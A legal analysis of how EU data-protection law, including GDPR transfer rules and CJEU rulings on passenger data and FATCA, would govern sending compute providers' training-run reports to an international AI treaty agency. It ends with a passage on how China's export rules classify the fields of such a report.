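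A provider that uploads a report to the agency's server therefore makes a transfer, whereas one that files with the German authority leaves the transfer to that authority. Letting agency staff read the file on a terminal in Frankfurt would keep copies out of the agency's hands, but it would still need a ground under Chapter V. The EDPB considers reading data on a screen from abroad to be a transfer, and the same reasoning seems to cover an inspector in the provider's own office, since an international organisation need not be abroad.

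People who send their own data do not make a transfer under this test. A doctoral student who pays for rented chips herself, for example, could report her training run to the agency directly. A company could not do the same, because it would also be disclosing its engineers' data.

### Why the agency's request is not enough

Chapter V applies in addition to the GDPR's ordinary rules. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) describe a two-step test in which the sender needs a legal basis for disclosing the data, and then a ground for sending them abroad. Two of the legal bases in Article 6 fit training-run reports. A legal obligation would suit the provider, and a task in the public interest would suit the national authority.

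Under Article 6(3), the "legal obligation" and "public task" grounds must both rest on EU law or on the law of a member state that binds the sender, so a letter from the agency isn't enough. The Frankfurt provider could try to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which need no statute, but the CJEU has made that difficult. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that a commercial company could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law-enforcement agencies, because that aim is unrelated to its business. Although an AI agency isn't a police force, a provider's interest in helping it verify a treaty is no more commercial.

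Germany would therefore need a law that obliges providers to file and lets the authority forward what they file. The law would have to pursue an objective of public interest and be proportionate to it. Germany could plausibly argue that requiring the 400 reports meets this test, but its argument for the register of 2 million accounts would be weak. If the EU itself concluded the treaty, the treaty text might be enough without a national law, provided it set out clearly who must report what. Most treaties leave such details to national legislation, so a prudent government would pass a statute anyway.

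### The decision on the European Patent Organisation

On 15 July 2025 the European Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation (EPO), a treaty body in Munich that grants patents for 39 European countries. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) lets companies and public authorities in the EU send personal data to the EPO without further authorisation. A similar decision about the agency would be the best outcome for the Frankfurt provider, because it would cover both direct uploads and reports that go through the national authority.

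The Commission examined the EPO much as it would examine a country's legal system. It began with the internal data rules, which the member states' representatives adopted in 2021 and which bind all staff. The rules define personal data as the GDPR does and treat coded data as personal, so an agency that copied them could not argue that coding the data in a report exempts it from them. Staff may use data only for specified purposes and compatible ones. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can object to its use. The organisation must notify its data protection officer of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

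The EPO may temporarily suspend some of these rights, for example during an internal investigation or a legal dispute. It has to weigh each case and record its reasons. An AI agency would need a similar power, because a company owner who could check at any time what data the agency held on her might learn that it suspected her company.

A data protection officer and a board of three outside experts oversee the EPO's data protection rules. The officer can enter any office and see any data, and carried out three audits in 2023 and four in 2024. The board reviews the officer's findings, and any remedies it endorses bind the organisation. The EPO's president appoints the experts for three-year terms, but they cannot have worked for the organisation in the previous ten years.

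A person who thinks the EPO has misused her data first asks the responsible department to review the matter, and can then complain to the board. The board gives an opinion and may recommend compensation. The EPO then makes the final decision and must explain in writing if it departs from the opinion. If she is still dissatisfied, she can ask for arbitration. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague appoints the arbitrator, the EPO pays the arbitrator's fees, and the award is binding. The EPO's own employees go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation instead.

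In May 2025, the EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) was broadly favourable to the draft, but asked the Commission to ensure that the board's powers were binding when it handled complaints. The Commission approved the EPO with the board's opinions still non-binding, so it presumably gave considerable weight to the arbitration that follows them. The EDPB had accepted that arbitration can replace a court for an organisation with immunity, as long as it is independent, binds the organisation, and allows for compensation and, where appropriate, sanctions. The EPO has extensive privileges and immunities, the treaty protections that keep an international organisation out of national courts and beyond national regulators, so the decision shows that immunity alone doesn't rule out adequacy.

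### Sharing with member states and with outsiders

The EPO has one set of rules for sharing data with public authorities in its member states and a stricter set for almost everyone else. A member state's authority must show that it needs the data for a specific purpose that follows from the EPO's duty to cooperate with it. The EPO must be able to show that sharing is necessary and proportionate, and must maintain the level of protection. But its rules do not explicitly require it to check whether the recipient's country protects personal data adequately.

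The EPO's rules for sending data to outsiders are similar to Chapter V. The EPO can send the data only if its president has found that the recipient's country protects data adequately, the recipient accepts safeguards, or a narrow exception applies. The president has accepted the countries that the Commission has approved, but not the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified American companies receive European data.

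The EDPB was uneasy about the lighter rules because some EPO members, such as Albania and Türkiye, are outside the EU and its data-protection law. The EPO normally writes data-protection terms into its agreements with national authorities, but the EDPB doubted that it could get police forces and security agencies to sign them. In the final decision, the European Commission pointed out that every EPO member is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, is subject to the court in Strasbourg, and has joined the Council of Europe's data-protection convention (Convention 108).

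### Could an agency with American and Chinese members qualify?

The United States and China have joined neither convention, so the agency could not justify lighter rules for its members in this way. The EDPB has also warned that ratification may not be enough by itself, and Russia has remained a party to Convention 108 even after leaving the human rights convention in 2022.

If the agency treated the United States and China as outsiders, it would need a legal ground for every disclosure of a European's data to either government. The Data Privacy Framework covers only companies that sign up to it, so it wouldn't cover disclosures to a US government department. China has no adequacy decision. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data received protection essentially equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed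 it.

The EPO precedent does help with surveillance law. When the Commission assesses a country, it examines the country's surveillance laws. For an international organisation, the EDPB looks instead at the organisation's own rules for handling governments' requests, and especially at whether it can refuse them, as the EPO's president can. Under this approach, the Commission would not have to approve Chinese or American intelligence law, as long as the agency could refuse both governments' requests and seemed likely to do so.

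However, when the regulators reviewed the EPO, it had never received a request for law-enforcement or national-security purposes. It holds the names and addresses of patent applicants and already publishes some of that information. The AI agency would hold unpublished details about the people who run the world's largest AI projects, and the intelligence services of several member states would like to have those details. Staff on loan from national ministries would be a weak point under any rules. So would the executive council in the If Anyone Builds It draft, which has seats for China, Russia and the United States. A report to the council would formally stay inside the organisation, but in practice those governments would have it.

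An agency with these members could probably meet the standard if its secretariat kept the personal data to itself and gave governments only findings about companies. It would probably fail if every government on the council could read the reports as filed. Some governments would dislike having to trust the secretariat's reading of the evidence. But they could still see how much computing each company used, and they rarely need personal data, such as an engineer's login times, to check compliance with a treaty.

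The founders of a new agency should not count on an adequacy decision in its first few years. The Commission began the formal procedure for the EPO in March 2025 and finished it in July, but by then the EPO's rules were almost four years old and its officer had audits to show. A new agency would have no such record. The Commission must also review each decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it if protection declines.

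### Agreements between public bodies

Without an adequacy decision, Article 46 allows a transfer if the sender provides appropriate safeguards and the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Two of these safeguards are meant for governments. One is a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public bodies, such as a treaty, which needs no approval from a privacy regulator. The other is an administrative arrangement, which need not be legally binding, but the competent regulator must authorise it.

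The EDPB counts international organisations as public bodies for this purpose, so the German authority could use either tool to send reports to the agency. A private company could use neither, because the guidelines expressly exclude transfers from a private entity to a public body. This is the main legal reason to prefer filing through the national authority.

The EDPB expects such an agreement to state its purposes and the types of data it covers, limit how long the recipient keeps the data, and provide for independent supervision. The German authority would have to be able to suspend transfers if the agency broke the terms. If the recipient's immunity rules out court action, the agreement can provide for arbitration or another binding procedure instead. The sending authority can also promise to pay compensation itself. An engineer whose data the agency had leaked could then claim compensation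 from Germany without having to sue the agency.

The hardest term for this agency concerns onward transfer, where the recipient passes the data to another country, organisation or person. The EDPB's default is that the agreement should forbid it. If the parties need an exception, the sending authority should normally have to give express permission beforehand, and the new recipient should commit to the same safeguards. Germany would then decide whether the agency could show a German engineer's details to the Chinese or US government. Those governments would presumably want the same control over their own reports, and the agency could end up holding reports that it may not share with anyone else.

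In *Schrems II* (2020), the CJEU held that safeguards under Article 46 must also give people essentially equivalent protection, so this route does not lower the standard. The parties can, however, write the protections down before the agency opens, without waiting for the Commission to assess how it behaves. The German authority must then judge for itself whether the agency can keep its promises, and answers to the regulator and the courts if it is wrong.

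Article 2(2) of the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law and member states' activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The provider's filing would almost certainly stay under the GDPR even if a government invoked this exclusion by calling the whole scheme a matter of state security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the CJEU applied EU privacy law to telecoms companies that had to give data to British intelligence agencies, because the companies were the ones handing the data over. It is less clear whether the GDPR would cover the authority's forwarding of the report. The exclusion might well apply if an intelligence service forwarded it to prevent an attack, but an office that registers cloud contracts looks more like an ordinary regulator. Even if the exclusion applied, the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions would remain in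 force.

### The securities supervisors' precedent

The best-known arrangement of this kind is between financial regulators. Under a 2002 multilateral memorandum, securities supervisors worldwide exchange names, bank records and trading records when they investigate market abuse across borders. The memorandum alone was no longer enough for transfers out of the EU under the GDPR, so the European Securities and Markets Authority and the International Organization of Securities Commissions negotiated an administrative arrangement. The EDPB gave a favourable opinion on it in February 2019, and it became the first arrangement to use this part of Article 46.

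Suppose the German supervisor suspects that a trader in Singapore used inside information from Frankfurt. The supervisor can send the trader's name and transactions to its counterpart in Singapore if that counterpart has signed the arrangement. The counterpart may use the data only for its regulatory work and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It generally needs the German supervisor's written consent before sending the data to another country, and it normally needs consent before sharing them with other bodies in Singapore. If Singapore's law compels disclosure, for instance in court proceedings, the arrangement allows it within limits and provides for notifying the German supervisor.

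The trader can ask either supervisor to correct or delete his data. If he complains and the supervisors cannot settle the matter, they can turn to non-binding mediation. The German supervisor suspends the transfers if it thinks its counterpart has broken the terms and has not corrected the breach. Each supervisor reviews its own compliance, and a group drawn from the supervisors checks how the arrangement works in practice.

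The supervisors made this work without signing a treaty or making foreign authorities subject to the GDPR, and the AI agency could copy much of their approach. The German authority could likewise withhold reports if the agency misused one. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because securities supervisors mostly send data about a particular suspect in answer to a particular request, whereas the agency would receive every report above a threshold, nearly all of them about people nobody suspects.

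The arrangement also predates *Schrems II*. In guidelines adopted after that ruling, the EDPB says that an agreement without access to the courts must offer equivalent guarantees, such as binding arbitration. Mediation that either side can ignore might not meet that requirement, so an agency would do better to copy the supervisors' rules on use and onward sharing but take its complaints procedure from the EPO.

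### Contract clauses and the dispute over immunity

A company that files directly needs another transfer tool from Article 46. Businesses most often use the standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote for exporters to sign with recipients abroad. The clauses give the people whose data is sent enforceable rights against the recipient, and they make disputes subject to a national law and national courts. A commercial recipient can agree to these terms, but an international organisation that signed them would give up part of its immunity in a contract with a cloud company.

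The United Nations has objected to this for years. In February 2024 its chief lawyer, Miguel de Serpa Soares, complained to the EDPB about new clauses that the Commission was drafting for international organisations. In his letter, *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), he argued that neither the EU nor its members may regulate UN bodies, directly or through the companies that deal with them. European companies often think that EU law obliges them to demand GDPR terms from the UN, and he called this an attempt at indirect regulation. He considered the draft clauses "wholly incompatible" with the UN's immunities and noted that the Commission had already declared the existing clauses inapplicable to UN organisations.

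Talus (2024), replying as chair of the EDPB, did not dispute the immunities. She said that a company or authority in the EU has to follow Chapter V whoever it sends data to, even if the recipient is not subject to EU law. She added that no organisation would have to use the new clauses, and that some had asked for them. Both positions seem right but incomplete. The UN can refuse to sign, and the company may then have no lawful way to send the data.

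The UN's objection extends beyond commercial contracts to a model arrangement for transfers from EU institutions, which De Serpa Soares rejected partly because it would have controlled onward transfers and provided outside oversight. An agency inside the UN system might therefore refuse the terms that the EDPB expects in agreements between public bodies. A new agency outside that system would have more freedom, because its founding states could limit its immunities or attach conditions to them from the start. The EPO met the EU's standard through rules that its own members adopted and bodies that it set up itself, an approach that addresses much of the UN's complaint about outside regulation.

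The Commission's draft clauses would not have suited the Frankfurt provider in any case, because they covered transfers by processors, which handle data on someone else's instructions. For its own customer accounts, the provider is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data. It could instead negotiate its own clauses with the agency and ask the regulator to authorise them under Article 46(3)(a). Those clauses could provide for arbitration instead of national courts. This might work for a handful of large providers, though it would be odd to make a treaty obligation depend on dozens of private contracts.

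Certification is another possibility. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the EDPB has for the first time recognised a certification scheme, Europrivacy, as a tool for transfers. Recipients outside Europe can apply for it even if they are not subject to the GDPR. The agency would have to submit its work to examination by a certification body and make binding commitments to follow the scheme's criteria, which raises the immunity problem again. The binding corporate rules in Article 47 are for transfers within a group of companies, so they are no use here.

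### The public-interest exception

Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or appropriate safeguards. Explicit consent is one ground, but it works poorly for treaty verification. Anyone hiding a training run would refuse, and an engineer can't freely refuse when her employer asks her to consent. Public authorities may not rely on consent when they exercise public powers. A company can sometimes rely on its own compelling legitimate interests, but only for a transfer that is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people.

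The most realistic route is Article 49(1)(d), which allows transfers "necessary for important reasons of public interest". The interest must be recognised in EU law or in the law of the member state that the sender is subject to, so one that matters only to the United States or the agency does not count. In its 2018 guidelines, the EDPB accepted that an international agreement can be evidence of such an interest if the EU or the member state is a party to it. A treaty to prevent dangerous AI development would be good evidence, and both the provider and the national authority could invoke it.

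It is much less certain that the exception can support a routine system. One argument that it can is that recital 112 gives exchanges between tax, customs and financial authorities as examples of transfers in the public interest, and authorities make many of these exchanges as part of their normal work. The GDPR also limits some of the other exceptions to occasional transfers, but not this one, and a government could argue that legislators left the limit out on purpose.

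The regulators accept the point about the wording but reject the conclusion. The EDPB's 2018 guidelines state that the public-interest exception cannot support large-scale, systematic transfers, because an exception must not become the rule. Its guidelines on public bodies repeat that the exceptions must be read restrictively and mainly concern occasional processing. Germany would send 400 reports a year, or about eight a week, under a standing legal duty, so its transfers would be routine. The register of 2 million accounts would fail even more clearly, because the sender must show that each transfer is strictly necessary.

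In an urgent case, the authority would have a good argument for sending personal data under the exception. For example, a provider might find that a customer was halfway through a training run that the treaty banned, and the agency might need the name of the person who could stop it. The exception is therefore worth keeping for emergencies, but the reporting system needs another legal ground.

### Foreign orders and Article 48

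Article 48 makes foreign orders for personal data enforceable only if they are based on an international agreement, and it refers to authorities "of a third country". Articles 44, 45, 46 and 49 mention international organisations as well as third countries, so the omission looks deliberate, and the better reading is that Article 48 does not cover a demand from the agency. A regulator could respond that the article is meant to protect people in Europe from orders that European law has not accepted, and that this purpose applies equally to an international body. JD Supra reported that the EDPB's guidelines on Article 48 concentrate on requests from foreign public authorities to private entities in the EU, and there seems to be no ruling on whether the article covers international organisations.

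Whether or not Article 48 covers the agency, the provider needs a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground under the rest of Chapter V. The agency's demand supplies neither if the article does not cover it, and if the article does, an agreement that makes the demand enforceable does not remove either requirement. The EDPB applies both requirements to any disclosure in response to a foreign authority's request.

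Article 48 would clearly apply if a member government itself demanded the data, for instance if the US Commerce Department ordered the provider's American parent company to produce a Frankfurt customer's details. A treaty that only required reports to the agency would not support such an order, and the same is true under Article 32 of the Data Act.

### The United Kingdom's test

A British provider would face a slightly different standard. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers can approve transfers to a country or international organisation if its protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. Public bodies that rely on an agreement must apply the same test, acting reasonably and proportionately. The test looks easier to meet than the EU's standard of essential equivalence, though no court appears to have compared the two for an international organisation. The Act also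 allows treaties listed by ministers to serve as the legal basis for a public-interest task, so Britain could rely on the agency treaty, if ministers list it, where Germany would need a statute. Agence Europe's *EDPB finds new UK data protection framework compliant* (2025) reports that the EU's regulators pointed to limitations in the new test and asked the Commission to monitor ministers' power to change the transfer rules by regulation. One reason for concern is that European data can flow freely to Britain under the EU's adequacy decision, and a British authority might then pass a German engineer's details to the agency under the British test.

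### A decision sequence for the sample report

In this example, the Frankfurt provider sends one report on customer 0417, a company with three owners, a billing contact and an engineer who administers the account. Germany, the United States and China have all joined the treaty.

1. The provider separates the fields about the five people from those about the company. The company's fields need no ground under Chapter V, though trade-secrets law and Article 32 of the Data Act may still protect them.
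2. It looks for a German or EU law that requires it to report the five people's data. If there is none, it keeps those fields, even if the agency has asked for them.
3. It checks whether the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the agency that covers these reports. If so, whoever the reporting law names as the sender, the provider or the authority, can send the whole report.
4. If there is no such decision, the provider files only with the German authority. The authority checks whether the treaty contains binding safeguards and whether the agency can keep them in practice, including when the American or Chinese government asks for the data. If both answers are yes, it can forward the report.
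5. If the safeguards are only in an administrative arrangement, the authority also needs the privacy regulator's authorisation before it sends anything about the five people.
6. If it has no adequate safeguards, the authority asks whether this report is an emergency. For a banned run already under way, it can send the one or two names that the agency needs under the public-interest exception, and record why.
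7. For an ordinary report, it forwards the company's fields and keeps the five people's data in Germany.

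## How European courts and regulators test treaties that order data transfers

Signing a treaty does not by itself make the German authority's transfers lawful. The EU's highest court has already blocked a signed treaty because of its data-protection terms, and a case about a Belgian treaty is now pending before it.

### Where a treaty ranks

A treaty that the EU concludes ranks above ordinary legislation such as the GDPR but below the EU's founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which rank equally. The CJEU said in *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) that such an agreement must be "entirely compatible" with the founding treaties. An AI treaty could therefore depart from some of the GDPR's detailed rules but could not authorise a transfer that violated the Charter.

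Germany would have less freedom if it joined without the EU. Recital 102 of the GDPR allows member states to make their own agreements on data transfers only if those agreements leave the regulation unaffected and appropriately protect people's fundamental rights. The whole GDPR would still apply to the German reports, regardless of the treaty's terms.

The Charter protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), a limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest that the EU recognises. For personal data, the CJEU allows only limits that are "strictly necessary", and it expects clear and precise rules with minimum safeguards against abuse. Despite the European Parliament's doubts, the Court held that a treaty can count as "law" for this purpose, because the Parliament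 has to approve such an agreement much as it approves legislation.

A member state or an EU institution can ask the Court to check a treaty before the EU concludes it. This procedure does not cover treaties that Germany makes on its own, so a challenge to one of those would probably come later, when somebody named in a report complained to a regulator. If the complaint succeeded, international law would still require Germany to send the reports to its treaty partners, so Germany would have to breach either the treaty or EU data-protection law.

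### The passenger-data agreement with Canada

Opinion 1/15 is the closest the Court has come to reviewing a scheme like the agency's. Canada requires airlines to hand over passenger name records, the files they create for each booking. An agreement signed in June 2014 would have let European airlines send 19 categories of this data, including names, itineraries, contact details, payment, baggage and general remarks. Canadian officials would have received the records before each flight, checked them automatically against risk models and other databases, and been allowed to keep them for five years. The European Parliament asked the Court for an opinion before deciding whether to consent.

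The CJEU accepted the basic scheme, including the transfer of every passenger's data. Fighting terrorism and serious cross-border crime can justify even a serious intrusion, and the Court was satisfied, on fairly thin evidence, that the data helped. The Commission admitted that it had no precise statistics, but reported that the records had led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one arrest per 157,000 travellers.

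The Court let Canada collect data on passengers whom nobody suspected because the checks were meant to find dangerous people the authorities did not already know about, and exempting some groups would have shown those people how to avoid detection. The Court also reasoned that the data check was part of the border control that everyone entering Canada must go through.

This second reason no longer applied once a passenger had gone home. If the checks had found nothing, the Court saw no connection, even an indirect one, between that person's data and the fight against terrorism. The Council and the Commission replied that criminal networks last for years and take a long time to investigate. The Court accepted this as a reason to keep data for five years, but only where there was objective evidence that a passenger might still present a risk.

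It also rejected several other terms. The replacement, *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), answers most of its objections.

| Subject | What the Court objected to in 2017 | What the new agreement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | "Etc." in the loyalty-programme heading, "all available contact information", and an open heading for general remarks | A fixed list of loyalty details and of the people whose contact details count; a narrower remarks heading |
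| Sensitive data, such as religion or health | Permission to transfer and use it | A ban on using it and a duty to delete it |
| Extra purposes | Vague permission to use data for overseeing public administration or obeying any court order | Court-ordered disclosure only in related proceedings or to protect an accused person's rights |
| Use after the border check | No independent review beforehand | Review by a court or independent body, except in urgent cases or to test the risk models |
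| Storage after departure | Five years for everyone | Up to five years, if objective elements connect the data with the agreement's purposes |
| Disclosure to other countries | Canada's own judgment of whether they protect data | A comparable agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision, with an exception for imminent threats |
| Notice | General information on a website | Individual notice of later use or disclosure, once it no longer endangers an investigation |
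| Oversight | Possible supervision by a body that takes instructions | One or more independent public authorities |

The new text still has some weaknesses. The remarks heading covers "Other Supplementary Information", which could include almost anything. Canada decides for itself whether objective elements justify keeping a record, though it must review the retention period every two years and report to the EU. The exception for imminent threats lets Canada send data to a country that has neither a comparable agreement nor an adequacy decision, if that country promises in writing to protect the data. The Court's 2017 list of required changes did not include this exception, and apparently nobody has asked the Court about the new version.

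Wahl (2025), in *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*, reports that the parties signed the repaired agreement in October 2024, the European Parliament consented in March 2025 and the Council concluded it that April. Canada's government put it before the House of Commons in September 2025, according to openparliament.ca (2025). In April 2026, almost twelve years after the parties signed the original agreement, EUR-Lex still listed the new one's entry into force as pending or unknown. An AI treaty that needed the same repair could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

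The agreement "does not constitute a precedent for other arrangements", according to its preamble. The Court's reasoning would still apply to an AI treaty because it comes from the Charter, though the clause may matter to diplomats. The reasoning would also apply to the draft EU-US framework on travellers' data, which national governments and legislators have yet to approve (Euractiv, *Données des voyageurs*, 2026).

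### The Belgian dispute over American tax data

The Belgian case concerns a treaty that a member state made by itself. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Under an agreement that Belgium signed in April 2014, Belgian banks send the data to the finance ministry, which forwards them to the US tax authority every year. A training-run report would take the same route through the German authority.

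The reports include names, addresses, birth dates, tax numbers, balances and income. According to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026), the dispute began with a man known as JC, who is a US national only because he was born in the United States. His bank asked him to fill in an American tax form in 2020, and he and an association of "accidental Americans" complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority that December.

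In May 2023 Belgium's data protection authority found the transfers of tax data under FATCA unlawful and prohibited them. It objected mainly that the agreement covered nearly all Belgian-Americans, although most posed no risk of tax evasion, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium ordered to stop 'illegal' sharing of 'Accidental Americans' tax data*. In December 2023 the ban was annulled by the Market Court, the part of the Brussels Court of Appeal that reviews regulators' decisions. Slaughter and May's *International transfers in the limelight again with Belgian decision on FATCA data* explains that the authority had not given enough reasons, so the annulment did not settle whether the transfers were lawful.

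The authority reached much the same conclusion in April 2025, with fuller reasoning. According to Regfollower, it found that the agreement did not state its objectives clearly and that Belgium sent more data than it needed to fight tax fraud. PPC Land adds that the ministry had not informed people properly or assessed the risks to them beforehand. This time the authority gave the ministry a year to comply rather than imposing an outright ban. The Belgian state appealed again.

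In November 2025 the Market Court referred thirteen questions to the CJEU (case C-804/25). PPC Land expects a judgment in 2027 or 2028. Until then the authority's findings are one regulator's view, and courts in other countries have disagreed with it. France's highest administrative court upheld the equivalent French agreement in 2019. *European Court to Decide Whether FATCA Violates Privacy Law* (Wallace, 2026), published on a tax-preparation firm's website, reports that Dutch and French courts ruled in FATCA's favour in 2026.

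The Market Court gave the 2019 French ruling little weight, partly because the CJEU had since decided *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022). In that case the Latvian tax authority had told a classified-advertising company to hand over details of everyone who advertised cars on its website, with no end date. The CJEU held that a tax authority may not collect personal data "in a general and undifferentiated manner", but it could still make bulk requests for data that it needed for a specific purpose, over a period no longer than strictly necessary. This helps the agency because the Latvian company, like a compute provider, held the data only as a result of its ordinary business.

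Several of the thirteen questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) would matter for an AI treaty. One is whether the safeguards must be in the treaty itself or can come from national law. Another is whether the GDPR's public-interest exception can cover automatic transfers of data about a whole group of people. The Court might not answer either question, because the Market Court asked them only in case the FATCA agreement lacks special protection as an older treaty.

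The second question is also disputed outside the courts. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that the leader of a group of accidental Americans wants the EDPB to confirm that its limits on large-scale, systematic transfers still cover automatic tax exchanges. He fears that draft EU legislation might suggest otherwise.

### Why Article 96 would not protect an AI treaty

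Article 96 of the GDPR protects data-transfer agreements that member states concluded before 24 May 2016, the day the regulation entered into force, if the agreements complied with the EU law of that time. These agreements stay in force until the parties amend, replace or revoke them. Legislators did not want to force governments to renegotiate every older treaty at once.

Belgium relies on Article 96 of the GDPR. The authority replies that the FATCA agreement never complied with the earlier law, and that in any case Article 96 is a narrow standstill clause that cannot protect a treaty indefinitely. The Market Court has asked who must prove compliance with the earlier law, and whether governments must try to renegotiate treaties that conflict with the GDPR.

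None of this would help a new AI treaty, which would miss the deadline by more than ten years. Governments also could not get round the date by adding training-run reports to an older agreement, such as one on scientific cooperation, because they would have to amend it, and Article 96 protects an agreement only until it is amended. Even if Belgium wins on this point, Germany could not use the same defence.

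### How much a training-run report reveals

The justification the agency would need depends partly on how much its reports intrude on people's lives. Passenger records can show where people go, whom they travel with, what they can afford and sometimes what illnesses they have. FATCA reports give bank balances. A training-run report on a company mostly shows that a few people own it or work there, which their colleagues and clients may already know. A government could fairly argue that collecting this information needs less justification.

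However, the CJEU treats any handover of personal data to a public authority as an interference with private life, even if the data are not sensitive and nobody is harmed. Some fields in the sample report also reveal more than business contact details, such as an engineer's login times and the names of owners, which can indicate who is very rich. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) describes the Court's September 2026 judgment on shareholder information, *Jautiva*, as following on from its ruling against public registers of beneficial owners.

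A recent opinion could help the agency with the access records. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar thinks a state could sometimes require telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The companies would have to keep the categories of data strictly apart, so that nobody could combine them into a precise picture of a person's private life. Szpunar found that the Belgian law in front of him failed this test. His opinion advises the Court but does not bind it.

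The agency could keep login times separate from names in the same way, since it would seldom need to combine them. This would be much harder with owners' names, because the agency would want those so that it could notice when several small accounts belonged to the same person.

### Reporting people whom nobody suspects

The harder objection is that nearly everyone named in the reports will have done nothing wrong. European courts look most closely at the collection of data about such people, and the Belgian authority made this its main complaint in 2023.

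The Canadian opinion partly answers it. If the treaty exempted universities, a company hiding a training run could rent its chips through one, just as a terrorist could exploit an exemption for certain passengers. A computing threshold is also a better filter than FATCA's. American nationality is very weak evidence of tax evasion, whereas a very large training run is the activity that the treaty exists to control. This argument is good for a threshold of 10²⁴ operations but much weaker for one of 10²², which two ordinary AI servers can reach.

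The Court's point about border control is harder to apply to cloud customers, because an engineer in Frankfurt isn't entering anyone's territory. The nearest equivalent would be a licensing scheme that required approval for large training runs. A customer who started such a run would be choosing a regulated activity and could expect some checks. A bakery owner who rents a little server space for her website hasn't made that choice, but she would still appear in the register of 2 million accounts.

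The hit rates would also favor the 400 reports over the register. If the reports exposed one banned run a year, that would be one case for every 2,000 people named, a far better rate than Canada's. If the register exposed one a year, the rate would be one in 2 million accounts. The Court has never set a minimum rate, and it might accept a very low one if the danger were grave enough. But a new agency would have no results, so its founders would have to argue from forecasts. The 400 reports would probably pass this part of the test if the threshold were high, but the register probably would not.

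### Purpose, fields, storage and access

The treaty would need a clear purpose. PPC Land reports that the Market Court saw a problem in purposes such as "implementing FATCA", which come close to justifying the data collection by the agreement that requires it. "Implementing this treaty" or "AI safety" would invite the same criticism, but detecting training runs above a stated number of operations would be specific enough. The purpose would also need to serve an aim that the EU recognises, and public security is the obvious candidate. The EU Court of Justice has not had to decide whether that aim covers a danger that has not yet happened and that many experts dispute. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed bulk retention of telecoms data for national security where a serious threat was "genuine and present or foreseeable", and the treaty's defenders would rely on the word "foreseeable".

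Some fields in the sample report are too loose. The payment field ends with "or similar", which is almost as vague as the "etc." that the Court rejected. The fields for security practices and incidents are as open-ended as the heading for general remarks. The treaty should also make its threshold binding on providers. Banks can choose whether to apply FATCA's $50,000 threshold, as the Market Court pointed out in its first question, and a cloud company might likewise report every customer to be safe.

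Once the agency has checked a run and found nothing wrong, it has little reason to keep the engineer's login times, just as Canada has little reason to keep a passenger's data after the passenger has flown home. The agency may need old records to detect a developer that spreads a forbidden project over several years. For most customers, it could look for such patterns in company names, dates and amounts of computing, which it could keep for longer because they are not personal data. The FATCA agreement has no storage limit, and the Market Court has asked whether it was lawful without one.

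Access to the data would probably cause the most trouble. The CJEU required an independent review before Canadian officials used the data beyond routine checks or passed them to other authorities. Under this rule, an agency would need an independent body to approve its investigators' requests for names, except in emergencies. Disclosure to the American or Chinese government would also require either an agreement between that government and the EU that gave equivalent protection or an adequacy decision covering the officials concerned, and neither exists for this purpose.

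People named in the data would need notice, a way to see and correct their data, and an effective remedy. The supervisor would have to be free of instructions from the agency's management and the member governments.

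## Checking whether a report is important data in China

In Europe, the difficult fields of a report are those about people. A Chinese provider also has to check the fields about machines, because China limits the export of data that could harm the state, even if the data identifies nobody. If a cloud company in Beijing had to file the sample report on one of its customers, its lawyers would sort the fields into the categories of Chinese law and probably spend most of their time on the category called "important data".

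### The categories

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines personal information much as the GDPR defines personal data, excluding anonymised information. The definition would cover the owners' names, the named contacts and most of the login records. Article 28 defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include financial accounts, so an individual's bank account number in the payment field would count as sensitive.

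Ownership information and login records are harder to classify. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* lists data that companies may export only after certain official procedures. Its banking chapter counts an individual's beneficial ownership as sensitive, but a cloud company is not a bank. The list also treats some details of a shopper's device as sensitive and details of a doctor's device as ordinary, so it gives little guidance on an engineer's login records.

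The category of important data comes from Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which grades data by their importance to the country and the harm that a leak or misuse would do. Article 62 of the Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, limits the category to data that could directly endanger the country or the public and that either come from particular sectors, groups or regions or reach a certain precision and scale. Article 21 also creates a more strictly controlled category, core data, for matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy. All other data are general data, which can leave China freely if they contain no personal information.

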